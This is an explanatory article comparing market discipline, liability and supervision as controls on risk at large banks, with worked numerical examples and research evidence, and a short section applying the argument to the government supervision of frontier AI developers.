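# Market discipline and supervision as controls on risk in systemically important firms, from banks to frontier AI developers

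## What are market discipline and supervision?

Market discipline and supervision are two ways to keep a firm from taking dangerous risks. Market discipline is pressure from people with money at stake in the firm, such as its lenders, depositors, shareholders, customers and insurers. Supervision is ongoing oversight of particular firms by public officials who can obtain inside information and use their discretion in acting on it. The choice between them matters most for systemically important firms, which are those whose failure or misconduct would do serious damage well beyond their owners, creditors and customers. Large banks are the standard example, and some writers now include the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

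People disagree about who should stop a firm from taking risks that could harm others. Supporters of market discipline point out that investors who stand to lose money have a strong reason to look closely, and that officials can be slow, outmatched or too friendly with the firms they oversee. Supporters of supervision reply that investors guard against their own losses, which may be a small part of the total, and see little beyond what the firm publishes. Nearly everyone would use both, so the disagreement is mainly about how far to rely on each, and for which kinds of firm.

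### How investors restrain a firm

A firm that lives on borrowed money has to keep persuading people to lend. In his speech *Market discipline and financial stability* (2001), Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, explained that markets can raise the cost of that money or reduce the amount, with the threat of failure behind both. His successor, Knight, called this pressure necessary but not sufficient for financial stability in *Three observations on market discipline* (2003). The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Disclosure as a Supervisory Tool* (2003) also counts customers and trading partners among a bank's monitors. For example, a company might move its accounts, or another bank might decline a long contract.

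Market discipline reduces risk only if investors notice a change in the firm's condition and price its shares or bonds accordingly, and managers then change course in response. In *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, Bliss and Flannery (2001) called the first step monitoring and the second influence, and observed that writing on banks often conflated them. The distinction matters for policy because a bond can lose value for the right reason without managers changing what they do, although a supervisor might still act on the warning. Bliss and Flannery found extensive earlier evidence of monitoring but very little about influence. Their own search for influence at US banks gave results they called "weak and, at best, mixed", though *Do Stock Markets Discipline US Bank Holding Companies* (2014) later reported that bank managers adjust their strategy after warning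 signals from the stock market.

Investors can clearly influence managers in extreme cases. Penn Central, an American railway company, had to file for bankruptcy when buyers of its short-term debt refused to renew their lending. Advocates of market discipline usually hope for something earlier and gentler, such as a bank cutting back a lending programme because its bonds have fallen slightly in price.

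The effect of market discipline also depends on which investors monitor the firm. Bondholders receive fixed interest at best and can lose the whole loan, so they have little to gain from extra risk. Shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, while their possible gain has no limit, so they may prefer a riskier strategy if the expected return is high enough, as Bliss and Flannery explain. Their pressure can push a bank towards risk. In *Increasing Global Financial Integrity*, Meyer (1999), then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, therefore saw promise in requiring the largest banks to issue subordinated debt, whose holders are repaid after other creditors if the bank fails. These holders share in the bank's losses but not its gains, which makes their attitude to risk close to that of the public body that insures deposits.

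### When the pressure works

Economists have drawn up several lists of what market discipline needs. *Market Discipline* (Lane, 1993), an International Monetary Fund paper on how markets might prevent unsustainable borrowing, gives four conditions: open capital markets, readily available information on what the borrower already owes, no expectation of a bailout, and a borrower that responds to market signals. Crockett's list for the financial system overlaps with Lane's. It requires that market participants have enough information, the ability to process it correctly, the right incentives, and some mechanism for exercising discipline.

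Combined, the lists amount to four conditions for market discipline. Investors must be able to see and understand the risk. They must bear the loss if things go wrong, so they must not expect a rescue. They must be free to take their money elsewhere. Managers must respond when investors do so, or preferably when they threaten to.

Each of these conditions is hard to meet. Information costs money to produce, and its producers cannot easily keep the benefit to themselves, so Crockett expected a chronic shortage. He cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, whose trading partners had known little about its positions. Interpreting the information is even harder. An asset's value depends partly on what other people believe about it, so investors tend to err in the same direction, and someone who bets against a boom can lose money for a long time before being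 right.

Crockett concluded that markets are reasonably good at ranking institutions against one another but poor at detecting when the whole system has grown riskier. The extra interest that lenders demand for risk tends to be lowest near the peak of a boom, when, in hindsight, the danger was greatest. Market pressure that comes late may also come suddenly. A bank run, for example, is a form of market discipline in which each depositor's effort to limit a loss can make the total loss larger.

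### What supervisors do

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* reduces supervision to strong powers to gather information and discretionary authority to act on it. In banking, supervisors gather information by reading internal documents, talking to auditors, risk managers and directors, and checking transactions against the bank's own policies. Hirtle and Kovner's *Bank Supervision* (2020), a research review by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a distinction between hard and soft information. A capital ratio is hard information, because anyone can verify it and a rule can refer to it. Whether a bank's risk managers are any good, and whether anyone listens to them, is soft information. It takes effort to gather and judgment to weigh, so it is difficult to write a general rule about it, which leaves supervisors to assess it.

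Supervisors have discretion over how to respond to a problem. An American supervisor can begin with a confidential notice, called a Matter Requiring Attention, that sets out what the bank has to fix. If the bank does too little, the supervisor can lower its rating, which may block mergers and new lines of business, and can go on to issue public orders, impose fines or limit the bank's growth. Supervisors did not always have these intermediate options. Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, recounts that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which has overseen national banks since the 1860s, could at first do little to a bank that broke the law short of closing it, so it sometimes let violations pass. Congress gave the federal agencies the power to issue cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and to impose civil fines in 1978.

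Critics of supervision focus on the problems this discretion can create. Wills, who supports it, lists several: arbitrary decisions, firms left unsure what compliance requires, officials who block useful innovations, and regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Tarullo, a law professor at Harvard, adds that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, so almost any bank failure can look like a failure of supervision. Crockett, comparing supervisors with markets, thought that supervisors see privileged information but have no obvious advantage in interpreting it. In his view, they can act more gradually than markets do, and their incentives make them prudent, but the same incentives may lead them to intervene too much or, in some conditions, to hold back when a bank is in trouble.

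### One loan book under different controls

Writers in this field use its terms loosely. Wills treats supervision as one approach to regulation, and Hirtle and Kovner note that much of the economics literature has used the two words interchangeably. But supervision and regulation have different functions, as do liability and insurance, which often come up in the same debates. Suppose a bank starts lending heavily to weak property developers at high interest rates. Its profits rise at once, but any losses come years later.

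Regulation, in the narrow sense of binding general rules, requires this bank to hold a minimum amount of capital (roughly, the shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses before creditors suffer any). Under the international rules in force when Meyer wrote, the minimum was 8 per cent of ordinary business loans, whether the borrower had the best credit rating or a junk rating. The bank could lend entirely to doubtful developers and stay within the rule. It could also sell its safest loans, for which 8 per cent was more than the risk warranted, and keep the worst. Meyer reported that banks were doing much the same thing through securitisation, the packaging of loans for sale to investors.

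A supervisor can object to the lending even though the bank has broken no rule. Examiners would read the loan files, ask who approved the loans and on what assumptions about property prices, and check whether the bank's controls had kept pace with its growth. They might then tell the bank to tighten its standards, slow down or hold more capital. Tarullo regards this as the proper modern task of supervision. He argues that the rules already reflect society's trade-off between the supply of credit and the danger of failures, and that the supervisor's distinctive job is to catch activities that undermine it, whether or not the bank meant them to.

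Bond investors who heard about the developers might demand a higher yield, which could raise the bank's funding costs enough that the new loans would not be worth making. The investors would be monitoring the bank and then influencing it, which depends on the bank disclosing enough for outsiders to tell the new loans from the old ones.

Liability works through the courts, after the harm is done. If the bank deceived its shareholders about the loans, they might sue, and the prospect of paying damages may make directors more careful. But a loan that turns out badly is not in itself a legal wrong, and a shopkeeper who loses customers in the recession after a bank collapse has, in practice, nobody to sue. A firm is also "judgment-proof" when a court could award more in damages than the firm could pay, and liability above its assets does not deter it.

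An insurer takes on a loss in return for a premium, and so has a reason to care about the risk. A private insurer that learned about the developers might charge the bank more or refuse cover, and to that extent insurance is a form of market discipline. Deposit insurance differs because the insurer is usually a public body, such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in the United States. If its premium does not rise with the riskiness of the lending, the cover makes risky lending cheaper for the bank.

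### Why large banks are a special case

Most firms need no supervisor, because the people who lose when the firm fails chose to deal with it. Large banks differ mainly because they create externalities, costs that fall on people outside the firm and its contracts. A failing bank can pass losses directly to other banks, and when it sells assets quickly to raise cash, prices fall and banks with similar holdings also lose money. Owners and managers do not fully account for these costs, so they accept a higher chance of failure than is best for society, as Hirtle and Kovner explain. Externalities on this scale make a firm systemically important. The other difficulties either result from these externalities or make them harder to control.

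Risk at banks is harder to control because outsiders cannot easily tell a bank's good loans from its bad ones, and some of its business can grow very quickly. Tarullo points to a deeper problem, which is that nobody can directly measure the risk of failure that bank rules aim to limit. The rules have to use stand-ins such as capital and liquid assets, and a bank may meet those requirements while its risk of failure grows. Supervisors can see more than outsiders, but most of what they find stays confidential, so investors do not automatically benefit.

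Implicit guarantees arise from the externality, because a government that fears the consequences of a collapse will be tempted to prevent it, and creditors know this. Tarullo recalls that in the crisis of 2007–09 the US government generally saved large banks, through arranged takeovers, emergency lending and, above all, injections of capital. An implicit guarantee is the expectation among creditors, not written in law, that the state will rescue large banks again. It gives creditors less reason to watch the bank and increases moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Deposit insurance, an explicit guarantee set by statute, has a similar effect. Meyer admitted that the official position sounded a bit contradictory, because governments build a safety net that weakens market discipline, add rules and supervisors to contain the resulting risk-taking,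 and then complain that market discipline is missing.

Withdrawing state guarantees would reduce moral hazard, but the externality would remain, since a bondholder who expects no rescue still has no reason to consider other people's losses. People disagree about how much withdrawal would achieve. Crockett accepted that badly designed safety nets let financial excesses build up for longer, but he also noted that instability was widespread in the decades leading up to the 1930s, when official safety nets were absent or much thinner. Hirtle and Kovner add that federal oversight of American banks predates federal deposit insurance, which began in 1933.

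### The three pillars of Basel II

In practice, banking authorities have combined these methods, most clearly in Basel II, a set of international standards from the Basel Committee. The Committee is a forum of central banks and supervisors, founded in 1974 and now with members from 28 jurisdictions. It proposed the framework in 1999 and published it in June 2004 for national authorities to implement. Basel II has three "pillars": minimum capital requirements, supervisory review and market discipline.

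Pillar 1 is regulation. The Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2004) kept the requirement that a bank hold total capital of at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. It made the weights far more sensitive to risk, partly to deal with the problem Meyer had described, and made more use of banks' own risk estimates in the calculation.

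Pillar 2 is supervision. Under the Basel Committee's *The Second Pillar*, supervisors review how each bank judges its own need for capital, and should be able to require more than the minimum. They look especially at risks that the formula captures badly or not at all, such as a concentration of loans to one kind of borrower, so they would notice the bank with the property developers here. Besides more capital, possible remedies include better risk management, tighter internal limits and stronger controls. The Committee warned that the review should not turn supervisors into the bank's managers.

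Pillar 3, titled "market discipline", requires banks to disclose information. Banks usually publish details of their capital and exposures twice a year, and large banks publish their capital ratios every quarter. They may withhold proprietary or confidential items. In *The New Basel Capital Accord* (2003), a late draft, the Basel Committee said the purpose was to complement the capital rules and the supervisory review. So even the market pillar relies on officials to make banks publish the information. It also addresses only part of what Lane and Crockett asked for, because a bank's creditors can read every disclosure and still expect a rescue.

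Officials widely agreed that such a mixture was prudent, but their agreement does not prove that it works. The Basel Committee itself says that the need to strengthen Basel II fundamentally had become apparent even before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Its successor, Basel III, kept and strengthened the three pillars and added requirements for systemically important banks.

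### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Wills, writing for the research organisation GovAI, argues that governments should supervise such companies, and he compares them with industries already under supervision, including aviation and nuclear power. He finds in each a complex technology that keeps changing, the potential for serious harm, and firms that know much more than the government does. He is concerned about externalities that ordinary liability might handle badly, meaning harms to society at large, such as the misuse of a model to develop weapons. He grants that many of these risks, especially the most serious, are still speculative. The comparison with banks is also imperfect in a way that matters for market discipline. A bank harms outsiders mostly by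 failing, whereas an AI developer could do great harm while solvent and profitable, with its lenders in no danger of losing money.

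## When should market pressure or liability be enough in theory?

When the conditions for market discipline hold, lenders can in theory keep a firm safe without help from officials, but this arrangement fails easily.

### Lenders who can see the risk

Suppose a bank has borrowed 90 and can put the money into one of two assets. The safe asset pays 100 for certain. The risky asset is equally likely to pay 120 or 60, an average of 90, so it is the worse investment by 10. For simplicity, assume lenders only want their 90 back on average.

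If the state insures the lenders, they accept a promise of 90 whichever asset the bank buys. The safe asset then leaves the shareholders 10. The risky asset leaves them 30 half the time and nothing otherwise, when limited liability means they do not have to cover the shortfall. That averages 15, so they prefer the risky asset. The state pays the lenders 30 half the time, an expected cost of 15. The shareholders gain only 5 of that, and the other 10 is waste.

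If the lenders are no longer insured and can see the asset before they agree terms, they still ask for 90 when the bank buys the safe asset. If it buys the risky one, they will recover only 60 in the bad outcome, so they need 120 in the good one to average 90. That is all the asset can pay, so the shareholders get nothing. The bank therefore chooses the safe asset without being ordered to, and keeps its 10.

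In *Market Discipline: The Role of Uninsured Depositors and Other Market Participants*, the economist George Benston explained that limited liability gives shareholders an option to leave lenders with the losses once these exceed the firm's assets. Lenders who understand this either withhold their money or charge for the option, so shareholders bear its cost. This gives shareholders a reason to reassure lenders, for example with collateral, audited accounts or a contract that restricts new investments.

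### Lenders who expect a rescue or cannot see the asset

If lenders are certain of a rescue, it has the same effect as insurance. They accept 90, and the bank takes the risk. Now suppose they see only an even chance that the state would pay them in full if the bank failed. They will ask for 100 on the risky asset, because they expect 100 in the good outcome and an average of 80 in the bad one. Shareholders can then expect 10 from the risky asset, the same as from the safe one. Once lenders think a rescue more likely than not, the bank prefers the risky asset. An implicit guarantee can therefore undo market discipline even when lenders are unsure of it, which is one reason economists have tried to measure the size of these guarantees at real banks.

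Lenders who expect no rescue have good reason to care about risk, but if they cannot see which asset the bank has bought, they must charge the same for both. If they ask for 90, the bank buys the risky asset and they lose money on average. Asking for more does not help, because a safe bank always pays the extra and a risky bank pays it only half the time. The lenders break even only at 120, when neither asset leaves the shareholders anything. The shareholders would be willing to promise to buy the safe asset, but lenders cannot check the promise.

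In this example the bank prefers the safe asset only if it owes less than 80. At exactly 80, either asset gives the shareholders an expected 20. A rule that made shareholders replace somewhat more than 10 of the borrowed money with their own would therefore lead the bank to choose the safe asset, even if its lenders were insured or couldn't see which asset it chose. This is the basic argument for minimum capital requirements, and it explains why they can substitute for market discipline.

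Real lenders can do more than set a price once. Banks can change their assets quickly after borrowing, so Benston, drawing on work by other economists, saw an advantage in deposits that customers can withdraw on demand. Hellwig (2006), in *Market Discipline, Information Processing, and Corporate Governance*, explained that depositors have a reason to watch the bank because it pays them in the order they arrive, so one who notices trouble early has a better chance of getting everything back. Hellwig also noted that when a firm has many financiers, each is tempted to leave the monitoring to the others, the same problem that led Crockett to expect a shortage of information. Benston accepted the reply that a few alert depositors may be enough, since a bank has to worry about losing the customers who are most likely to leave.

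Benston thought depositors could judge a bank at least as well as ordinary creditors judge other companies. He argued that banks publish reports in a comparable form, while other companies' accounts often leave out important assets such as research and patents. But he expected officials and legislators to keep bailing out uninsured depositors, particularly at large banks, so he preferred to rely on higher capital, subordinated debt and a system of early official intervention.

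### Losses that no lender bears

Even lenders who see everything and expect no rescue protect only themselves. If the risky asset instead paid 150 or 60, an average of 105, the lenders would again ask for 120. The shareholders would then expect 15 from the risky asset and 10 from the safe one, so the bank would take the risk, and the lenders would not object because the 120 compensates them. But if the bank's failure also cost outsiders 40, they would lose 20 on average. Counting that loss, the risky asset is worth 85 and the safe one 100.

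For this choice to change, the bank would have to bear the outsiders' loss itself. Neither better disclosure nor a binding promise never to rescue anyone would make it do so. Liability is meant to, but the outsiders in this example would be suing a failed bank that has 60 in assets and already owes its lenders 120.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four considerations for deciding when liability is enough and when binding safety rules should take over (*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, 1984). They are who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

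Liability often has the advantage because the people who create a risk know more about it than a regulator does. His example is a tree in someone's garden that might fall on a neighbour's garage. The owner knows far more about the tree than any agency could, and a court has to consider the case only if the tree falls. But an agency may know more about a risk that takes medical or ecological expertise to assess.

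Liability also costs less to administer when harm is rare, because courts act only after an accident, whereas a regulator must check firms whether or not anything goes wrong. But a firm may be unable to pay for a major disaster, and victims may not sue. They may be unable to trace a cancer to its source, for example, or each may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit.

Shavell made the comparison exact in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm spends an amount *x* on care. More care lowers *p(x)*, the chance of an accident, which would do harm *h*. Society wants the level of care that makes the total expected cost as small as possible:

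*x + p(x) × h*

A firm that faces only liability minimises a different sum:

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the chance that victims sue after an accident, *y* is the value of the firm's assets, and *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two sums are identical and the firm takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little. Once the possible harm exceeds the firm's assets, further increases in harm don't change what the firm does.

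The regulator in Shavell's model can compel a firm to take care but does not know how dangerous each firm is. It therefore has to set one standard for all of them, and the best choice is the level that would suit a firm of average danger. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Supervisors try to gather the information this regulator lacks, so a good supervisor could reduce the error by asking more of the more dangerous firms.

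Whether he favors liability, regulation or both depends on how far firms' inability to pay and their chance of escaping a lawsuit weaken liability. If they do not weaken it at all, liability alone is best. If they weaken it so much that no firm would do more than the standard requires, liability adds nothing and regulation alone is best. Between these extremes, society should use both, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need. The standard sets a minimum for the safer firms, and the fear of damages pushes the more dangerous ones above it. This result holds if the most dangerous firm, facing liability alone, would take more care than the best stand-alone standard requires.

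In Shavell's numerical example, an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm, and the best standard under regulation alone requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. His three cases differ only in how much firms own and how often victims sue.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method if society can use only one | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
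| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the last case, the standard is as high as it would be without liability, and the threat of a lawsuit has no further effect.

Shavell also considered a regulator who knows something about the danger that firms do not. If firms underestimate a risk they all share, liability fails for an additional reason, because they will take too little care. A standard can correct this. If firms overestimate the risk, liability alone may produce more than enough care.

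The model assumes that courts get the damages right. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, studied what happens when courts make errors. Unpredictable lawsuits then become a risk for firms and discourage entry and innovation that would benefit society. They argued that it can be better for officials to find out in advance how risky firms are and set safety standards accordingly. Firms that comply should then be exempt from liability in some situations and face reduced penalties in others. This would depart from the usual legal principle, which Shavell reported with apparent approval, that obeying a regulation does not protect a firm from liability. Removing liability looks much riskier where regulators know little, since the fear of damages made the more dangerous firms exceed the standard.

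### A trillion-dollar harm and a $100 billion firm

A firm's inability to pay matters most for tail risks, which are very unlikely events with extremely large losses. Suppose a firm's product has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $2 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by 0.5 per cent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion. That is $3 billion more than the precaution costs, so the firm ought to take it.

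If the firm is worth $100 billion, however, it is judgment-proof against most of the harm, because its owners cannot lose more than that. The precaution reduces their expected loss by only half a per cent of $100 billion, or $0.5 billion. They would be spending $2 billion to save $0.5 billion, so they decline.

The owners would need at least $400 billion at stake before the precaution paid for itself, since half a per cent of $400 billion is $2 billion. That assumes victims would certainly sue and win. If the chance of their doing so were one in two, the firm would need $800 billion at stake. If it were below 40 per cent, even a firm that could pay the whole trillion would decline to take the precaution.

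Even careful owners who know the exact probabilities may be right, from their own point of view, to refuse the precaution. Their investors would agree, so market discipline does not supply the incentive that liability fails to provide. A smaller firm has even less reason to take the precaution, although it might be capable of the same harm.

One remedy is to tax the firm on the expected harm before any harm occurs. The tax would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it. The firm could afford either amount, so it would spend $2 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion in tax. But the state would have to estimate both probabilities, and for an event that has never happened, its estimates may be little better than guesses. Liability does not need such estimates, as Shavell (2011) noted in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*. He recommended full use of liability, with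 a tax only to make up for cases in which victims would not sue. Insurance is another possible remedy. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists the presence of judgment-proof firms among the conditions that give insurers room to reduce harm, including at frontier AI developers.

### When supervisors rely on market prices

If investors know something that supervisors do not, supervisors could watch the price of a bank's shares or bonds and step in when it falls. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) showed in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* that this arrangement can undermine itself, because investors who expect the supervisor to step in will pay a price that already includes the expected benefit of intervention.

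Suppose a supervisor wants to intervene at any bank whose shares would be worth less than 50 without intervention, and that intervening adds 10 to the shares' value. A weak bank's shares would be worth 45 without intervention, but investors expect the supervisor to step in, so they pay 55. A healthier bank's shares are worth 55 without intervention, and investors expect none, so they also pay 55. A supervisor who sees only the price cannot tell which bank needs intervention.

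If the supervisor assumes that a price of 55 means a healthy bank, no share price for a sick bank is consistent with the supervisor's response to it. At a price of 55, the supervisor would leave the sick bank alone, so investors would pay only 45 for its shares. But a price of 45 would prompt the supervisor to intervene, which would make the shares worth 55. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trading, in which dealers decline to make a market because they would lose money.

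The supervisor can avoid this problem if it has good enough information of its own. If its estimate of the bank's value is always off by less than 5, it can tell 45 from 55 and then use the price to work out the exact value. In the model, the supervisor's largest possible error must be less than half of what intervention adds. If the error is only slightly below that limit, the supervisor may still misread the market, intervening too often when watching share prices or too seldom when watching bond prices. Bond and colleagues reached this result even though they assumed that investors know the bank's condition perfectly, so good market information makes inspection more useful but cannot replace it.

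Some interventions do not create the ambiguity. If the supervisor's action reduced the value of the shares by 10, for example by selling the bank's assets in a hurry to pay depositors, every bank below 50 would trade below 40 and every bank above 50 would trade above 50. The ambiguity comes from actions that investors welcome. There is some evidence that it arises in practice. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which the debt of weaker banks rose in price after an unexpectedly poor examination rating, apparently because investors expected the supervisor to improve matters.

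As partial remedies, Bond and colleagues suggested that the supervisor could watch share and bond prices together, publish its own information, or encourage a market in which people bet on whether it will intervene. Either of the first two measures prevents a moderately well-informed supervisor from intervening by mistake, but neither is enough for one that knows very little. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) later found that a government sometimes does best to commit to relying less on prices, so that it does not discourage the trading that makes them informative.

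Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) described how the prospect of intervention can discourage investors from trading on what they know. An investor who discovers that a bank is in trouble hopes to profit from the knowledge. If an intervention is likely to repair the bank, the knowledge is worth less, and the investor becomes reluctant to place the large trades that would have alerted the authorities. So a policy of acting on market warnings may lead to fewer warnings. This is a problem for proposals, such as the one for subordinated debt, that rely on bond prices to guide supervisors as well as to restrain bankers.

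### Imperfect officials

Supervisors have limited knowledge and interests of their own, so these failures of markets and courts do not make an easy case for supervision. Hellwig's advice to compare market discipline with the actual alternatives applies equally to anyone who would replace it with supervision.

Benston explained why officials might make both of the mistakes Crockett described. They intervene too much in normal times because people blame them when a bank fails but rarely thank them when a risky loan turns out well. They hold back once a bank is in trouble because closing it brings immediate criticism. If they delay, the bank might recover, or they might have moved to another job by the time it fails.

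Delay in closing an insolvent bank can be expensive. Suppose a bank owes 90 to insured depositors and has assets of only 85. Closing it now would cost the insurer 5. If it stays open, its shareholders have nothing to lose, so they may prefer a gamble that pays 120 or 40 with equal chance. That gamble would cost the insurer 25 on average. But there is also an even chance that the bank becomes solvent again, so a supervisor who worries mainly about blame may prefer the gamble too.

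Officials may also lack information. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell firms apart, so the standard it sets is wrong for almost all of them. A supervisor can ask to see a firm's documents, but the firm has some choice about what to emphasise.

Regulatory capture could make both problems worse. A firm has a large stake in each decision and deals with its supervisor constantly, while most of the public will never hear of the decision. Capture can lead to strictness as well as leniency. Benston observed that cautious bankers tend to praise officials for restraining more adventurous competitors, particularly those who have been taking their customers. A supervisor who listened to them might protect established banks from competition while appearing strict. The theory gives no reason to assume that capture is rare among bank supervisors, though how common it is has to be settled by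 evidence.

Benston asked whether officials would behave like private lenders with their own money at risk, but that test is sensible only when losses fall on lenders or the deposit insurer and not on outsiders. In the example with the asset that paid 150 or 60, well-informed lenders were content with a risk that made society worse off, and an official who seemed too cautious to them might have been about right.

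The trillion-dollar example shows roughly how good an official's judgment must be to improve on liability. Suppose the official can require the $2 billion precaution but is unsure whether it works. If it works, it is worth $5 billion, and if not, the money is wasted. Requiring it is worthwhile on average if the chance that it works is above 40 per cent. An official with quite poor judgment could therefore do better than liability, under which the $100 billion firm never takes the precaution. A captured official who never required it would do no better than liability and would cost money as well.

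The comparison reverses when the harm is small enough for the firm to pay for it. If the possible harm were $50 billion, the same precaution would save society only $0.25 billion, and a firm that expected to pay for the damage would correctly refuse to spend $2 billion on it. An overcautious official who required the precaution anyway would waste $1.75 billion.

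## Do investors and depositors restrain risk at large banks?

Investors are fairly good at telling weak banks from strong ones, but there is much less evidence that their opinions change what bank managers do. Before the 2007–09 crisis, investors also missed a rise in risk across the whole system, much as Crockett had feared.

### Who notices trouble first?

In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) tested whether supervisors or investors knew more about large US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks and sell shares and bonds to the public. They compared supervisors' confidential assessments with bond ratings and indicators from the stock and bond markets. They tested whether each source helped forecast changes in the others, and which best predicted the companies' later performance.

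Supervisors and bond-rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other, while supervisors' assessments and stock-market indicators were only loosely related. Supervisors were generally worse than either the bond or stock market at predicting performance, unless they had recently inspected the company on site. Inspection findings soon go out of date, whereas share prices change every day. Berger and colleagues thought that differing incentives might also explain part of the result. That seems plausible, because supervisors worry mainly about failure and have less reason than shareholders to forecast an ordinary fall in profits. The data cover 1989 to 1992, when many American banks were failing and investors had strong reason to pay attention.

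Lopez, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that share and bond prices signalled changes in supervisors' ratings of bank holding companies up to a year before supervisors assigned them. Furlong and Williams, in *Financial Market Signals and Banking Supervision*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that market prices reflect bank risk and agree closely with supervisors' findings. They also described a study that casts some doubt on the idea that banks are unusually hard to understand. Dealers in a company's shares leave a wider gap between their buying and selling prices when they fear that other traders know more than they do. The size of this extra gap for large banks suggested that investors could value them about as well as similar companies in other industries.

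Bondholders' attention to risk seems to depend on whether they expect to lose money. Forssbæck (2011), in *Divergence of risk indicators and the conditions for market discipline in banking*, recounts that studies of American banks in the 1980s disagreed about whether riskier banks paid more to borrow. Flannery and Sorescu (1996), in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, helped explain the disagreement by following yields on subordinated debt from 1983 to 1991. According to Bliss and Flannery, it is doubtful that holders of this debt felt much at risk for most of the 1980s, but by the end of the decade its yields clearly varied with each bank's chance of default. The US government had meanwhile become less willing to protect bondholders when banks failed, and Flannery and Sorescu concluded that investors had responded to the change.

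Nobody can observe a bank's true risk, so when a market price disagrees with a credit rating or a figure from the bank's accounts, either measure could be wrong. Most of these studies conclude that the market has missed something. Forssbæck tried to correct this weakness by examining where the two kinds of measure diverged, using data from 1994 to 2005 on several hundred banks around the world. If the measures diverge more in countries where the conditions for market discipline are good, the accounts are probably the less reliable measure there.

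One study found that accounting measures were more informative than the extra yield on subordinated debt, except in countries with the strongest institutions, where the yield was more informative. A measure that combined market and accounting data did best everywhere, which supports using prices alongside other information about a bank.

Depositors can also distinguish riskier banks from safer ones, even when the state insures their deposits. Martinez Peria and Schmukler (2001), in *Do Depositors Punish Banks for Bad Behavior?*, found that depositors in Argentina, Chile and Mexico in the 1980s and 1990s withdrew money from riskier banks and demanded higher interest from them, especially after banking crises. Deposit insurance did not seem to weaken the effect. Nier and Baumann (2002), in *Market Discipline, Disclosure and Moral Hazard in Banking*, took this as a sign that depositors do not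 always trust an official guarantee.

In a much larger comparison, by contrast, the extra interest that riskier banks paid on deposits shrank on average after a crisis. In *Banking crises and market discipline*, Cubillas, Fonseca and González studied 79 crises between 1989 and 2007, using data on up to 2,593 banks in 66 countries. They measured the extra interest before each crisis and again from three years after it began. It shrank most in countries where market discipline had been working.

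Discipline weakened more where the government responded to the crisis by guaranteeing all deposits, letting banks operate below the solvency rules, putting public money into their capital or nationalising them. Emergency lending to banks had no such effect. These results come from only 18 countries, so they are less secure than the overall finding. They suggest that the two studies can be reconciled if depositors become more careful after a crisis in which they could have lost money, but less careful after one in which the state protected everybody.

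### Do managers respond to investors?

Bliss and Flannery tested whether investors influence managers at 107 US bank holding companies, using 2,490 quarterly observations from 1986 to 1997. If investors have influence, a fall in the price of a company's shares or bonds should affect what its managers do over the next few quarters. The managers' response should also be something investors want, so the price of the shares or bonds should rise when managers do more of it than expected.

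Suppose a bank's share price falls and the bank then issues new shares. This would count as beneficial influence if shareholders generally welcomed unexpected share issues, and as perverse influence if they disliked them. Bliss and Flannery applied the test to 18 measures of managers' behaviour, including dividends, share issues, growth in assets, staff numbers and reliance on uninsured borrowing. They controlled for changes in each bank's loans, income and losses that might have prompted the same behaviour.

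Past returns on shares and bonds helped to predict 12 of the 18 measures, though they added little to what the other information predicted. In the second step, unexpected actions rarely had a clear effect on share or bond prices, so it was usually impossible to tell whether managers had done what investors wanted. Bliss and Flannery then tried a cruder test that considered only the direction of each effect. For bondholders, it found eight significant cases of beneficial influence and seven of perverse influence. For shareholders, the figures were eight and four.

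This test would miss any risk that managers avoided because they feared investors' reaction. Bliss and Flannery acknowledged this and regarded their estimate as probably a lower bound. Raghuram Rajan, an economist who commented on the study, pointed out that if market discipline worked perfectly, managers would never give investors cause for complaint. Prices would move only because of events outside managers' control, and the test would find no influence. He added that a price may fall furthest when investors are convinced managers cannot or will not fix a problem. Managers would then take no action after the worst falls, even if they often responded to smaller ones.

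Bliss and Flannery thought it unwise to leave the job of restraining banks to investors, because their study found no evidence that supervisors could rely on investors' influence. The study does not prove that investors lack influence.

Deposit insurance may help explain the weak results. Discussing the study, the economist Charles Calomiris observed that before US deposit insurance, a bank whose capital fell had to respond or lose its deposits. A modern bank can replace departing bondholders with insured depositors, who have no reason to leave. Furlong and Williams noted that a bank that benefits from cheap insured deposits may also be willing to pay bondholders more and keep taking the risk.

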